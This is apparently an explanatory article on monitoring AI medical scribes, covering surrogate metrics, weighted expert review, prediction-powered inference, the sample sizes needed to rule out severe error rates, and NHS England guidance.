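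The reason they consider most important is that people act on the surrogate. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumour didn't disappear, which narrows the difference in survival. Similarly, if a scribe highlights passages where the recogniser had low confidence, and doctors check those passages carefully, the final notes may have the fewest errors there. Comparing confidence with the errors in the final notes would then make confidence look useless, although it led doctors to the errors.

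A surrogate can pass the second check. In eight trials of drugs for another group of breast cancer patients, the effect on survival without recurrence accounted for 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. Using this surrogate could roughly halve the length of a trial.

But a surrogate may stop working when treatments change. In advanced bowel cancer, researchers used the time until the disease got worse as a surrogate for survival. When only one family of drugs was available for patients' next treatment, a treatment's effect on the surrogate accounted for 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis, after more drugs had become available, it accounted for 46%. AI developers can replace a model several times a year, so evidence that a metric works could go out of date much faster.

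### Testing a metric before relying on it

An organisation can apply the same reasoning to its own system:

1. Have experts grade a random sample of outputs for severity, without seeing the cheap metric.
2. Do this for each version and each important group, such as speakers of a particular language, and compare the change in the metric with the change in severe errors.
3. Grade extra outputs that look suspicious, and correct for the extra ones when calculating totals.
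4. Repeat the test after each change of model.

Experts should grade both versions on the same inputs if possible. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used human ratings from the WMT translation contests to calculate that rating two systems on different texts raised the variance of the comparison by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. At 181%, a team would need 2.8 times as many ratings for the same precision. A clinic could avoid this by running the old and new recognisers on the same recordings, if it has permission to keep them.

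One comparison is seldom enough to accept or reject a metric. Suppose an update really halves the severe error rate, from 2% to 1%, and experts grade 500 separate notes from each version. They would have only about a 26% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. WER uses every word, so it could easily show a significant fall and then seem misleading, even though the severe error rate had also fallen.

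Medical researchers make this mistake too, according to *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*. It simulated cancer screening trials in which the surrogate was valid. The trials showed a significant effect on the surrogate 76% of the time, but on deaths only 37%.

Pooling many comparisons helps, but a single hospital may see only two or three versions a year. Even the 22 trials in the later bowel cancer analysis left an uncertainty range of 24% to 68%. A vendor or a national health service can combine results from many hospitals, so it is better placed to run this test.

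### Reviewing suspicious cases more often

Severe errors are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. Reviewers can find more by reading a larger share of the outputs that a cheap metric flags, such as notes based on low-confidence transcripts, than of the rest. To estimate the overall rate of severe errors, they must then weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of all outputs.

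Suppose a clinic produces 10,000 notes a month and software flags 500 of them. Reviewers read 250 flagged notes and 250 others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 500 | 9,500 |
| Reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Severe errors found | 50 | 2 |
| Notes that each reviewed note represents | 2 | 38 |
| Estimated severe errors | 100 | 76 |

The estimated total is 176 severe errors, a rate of 1.8%. Dividing the 52 observed errors by the 500 reviewed notes would give 10.4%, almost six times too high.

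The clinic should keep reading unflagged notes. Reviewers found only two errors there, but those two represent 76 errors, or 43% of the total. Unflagged notes also account for most of the uncertainty, so the clinic should devote about four-fifths of its reviews to them if it wants a precise total. If it mainly wants examples of severe errors to study, it should read more of the flagged notes.

### Correcting a cheap score with expert grades

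Another way to save effort is prediction-powered inference, which combines a cheap score on every output with expert grades on a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the model that supplies the scores. The experts do have to grade a random sample of the same outputs. For an average, such as the share of notes with a severe error, the estimate is:

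estimate = expert average on the graded notes + λ × (cheap average on the other notes − cheap average on the graded notes)

The number λ sets how much the cheap score counts toward the estimate. When λ is 0, the score has no effect. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose λ automatically from the data.

Suppose a clinic has 20,000 notes and doctors grade a random 400. They find severe errors in 24 (6%). An LLM judge flags 36 of the same 400 (9%), including 18 of the 24 that the doctors found. It also flags 8% of the other 19,600 notes. The graded sample has a slightly higher share of flagged notes than the rest, and probably a slightly higher share of severe errors too, so the estimate for all 20,000 notes should be a little below 6%.

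| Method | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8.0% | 7.6% to 8.4% |
| Doctors alone | 6.0% | 3.7% to 8.3% |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 5.0% | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| Combined, λ = 0.47 | 5.5% | 3.6% to 7.4% |

The judge alone gives a very narrow interval around a figure that is probably too high. Combining the judge's grades with the doctors' at λ = 1 is slightly less precise than using the doctors' grades alone, because this judge makes too many mistakes to be weighted that heavily. The best value of λ, 0.47, gives the same precision as having doctors grade about 600 notes, so the judge saves a third of the grading.

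Gao and colleagues tested the method on translation systems by repeatedly drawing small samples from texts that people had already rated and estimating how much better one system was than another. The 95% intervals from the language-model metric GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA with human ratings contained it about 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

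When there are many more ungraded outputs than graded ones, the share of expert grading saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric and the experts' grades. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the grading, but 0.3 saves only 9%. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals in Gao and colleagues' tests, though by much less than the learned metric MetricX.

The method is least reliable when severe errors are rare, which is where safety matters most. Gao and colleagues warn that the standard calculation can give too many false positives in small samples. In the extreme case, the doctors find no severe errors in the sample. The data then show no link between the judge's flags and severe errors, so λ is automatically set to 0. The estimated rate is 0% with a confidence interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that severe errors never happen.

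### How many clean reviews does it take?

A simple formula gives a sensible answer when reviewers find nothing. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the probability of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. After 300 clean reviews, the clinic can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean reviews, and more if reviewers find any severe errors:

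| Rate to rule out | No severe errors found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 reviews | 474 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

A system can meet the limit and still fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit in the middle row, the chance that all 3,000 reviews will be clean is only 22%. A clinic that wants a good chance of passing needs either a much safer system or a larger sample.

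The 3,000 cases also have to be independent. If 30 doctors each supply 100 notes, and each doctor's notes tend to have similar problems, the sample contains less information. Even a correlation of 0.02 between notes by the same doctor would make 3,000 notes equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. Reviewers also miss errors and disagree about severity. If they recognise only 80% of severe errors, the clinic needs 3,750 clean reviews.

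Doctors at the University of California, Davis, needed 38 seconds per draft to enter grades from memory. At that rate, 3,000 reviews would take about 32 hours. If reviewers instead compared each note with a recording, and each comparison took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 750 hours.

A small random sample of notes is worth reading because it can expose a bad system with far less work than certification takes, even if it could never certify a good one. If 5% of notes have a severe error, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

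Buyers sometimes rely on a very small test to show that severe errors are rare. In a procurement examined by the Auditor General of Ontario, AI scribes were tested on two recordings. If a scribe made no severe error on either, a buyer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would make severe errors on fewer than 78% of recordings.

### The case for cheap metrics

Expert review is slow to detect changes. Suppose a clinic grades 20 notes a week and its severe error rate jumps from 1% to 5% after an update. Reviewers would go from finding about one severe error every five weeks to finding one a week, and they could need several weeks to be sure the rate had risen.

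A metric that is easy to compute could show the change on the same day. If the clinic produces 1,000 notes a day and software normally flags about 100 for low confidence, chance alone will move that number by about 10 from day to day, so a jump to 150 would be obvious. The metric doesn't need to measure severity for this, because someone can read the flagged notes to find out what went wrong.

Software can also compute a cheap metric on every patient's notes. If 2% of patients speak a particular language, a random sample of 500 notes will include only about ten of theirs, far too few for reviewers to notice that the recogniser has started to fail in that language.

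Too many alarms can cancel these benefits. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a metric is more than three standard deviations from its usual value. If the metric follows a bell curve, a daily check gives about one false alarm every 370 days. But a clinic that tracks 20 unrelated metrics would get one about every 19 days, and staff may start to ignore them.

The main weakness of these metrics is that a lack of alarms is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since confident mistakes don't trigger a low-confidence alarm. They are therefore well suited to catching gross failures between expert reviews, but they can't replace the reviews.

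### What regulators ask for

US work on monitoring is at an early stage. Rao and colleagues' publication for the national standards institute lists problems and open questions but sets no requirements. Workshop participants wanted baselines for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. They also worried about the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get. They had not settled how often to re-evaluate a system or how to balance automated checks with human ones.

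England has more specific advice for AI scribes. In its second version, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) tells health organisations to audit clinical notes continually, review incident reports and confirm that a product works for patients with different accents. Organisations should also collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and compare the performance it reports with what they observe. That comparison could reveal that a metric looks good in the manufacturer's tests but not in the clinic.

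Their own checks matter more because suppliers self-certify for NHS England's national register, and NHS England checks only that the submissions are complete. Some scribes also fall outside medical device rules, which legally require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the medicines regulator in July, confirms this for some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest medical codes for a clinician to review.

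The letter still expects hospital boards to monitor risks. It also tells them to secure contracts that let them check performance throughout the term, including when the vendor updates the AI model. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also suggest re-evaluating scribes when the underlying model changes, and argue that vendors have little commercial reason to publish safety data unless a regulator demands it.

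NHS England plans to publish more guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027. The current guidance sets no maximum rate for severe errors and no minimum number of notes to audit. A hospital that wants to rule out a severe error rate above one in 1,000 notes has to choose that limit itself and find staff to review about 3,000 notes.
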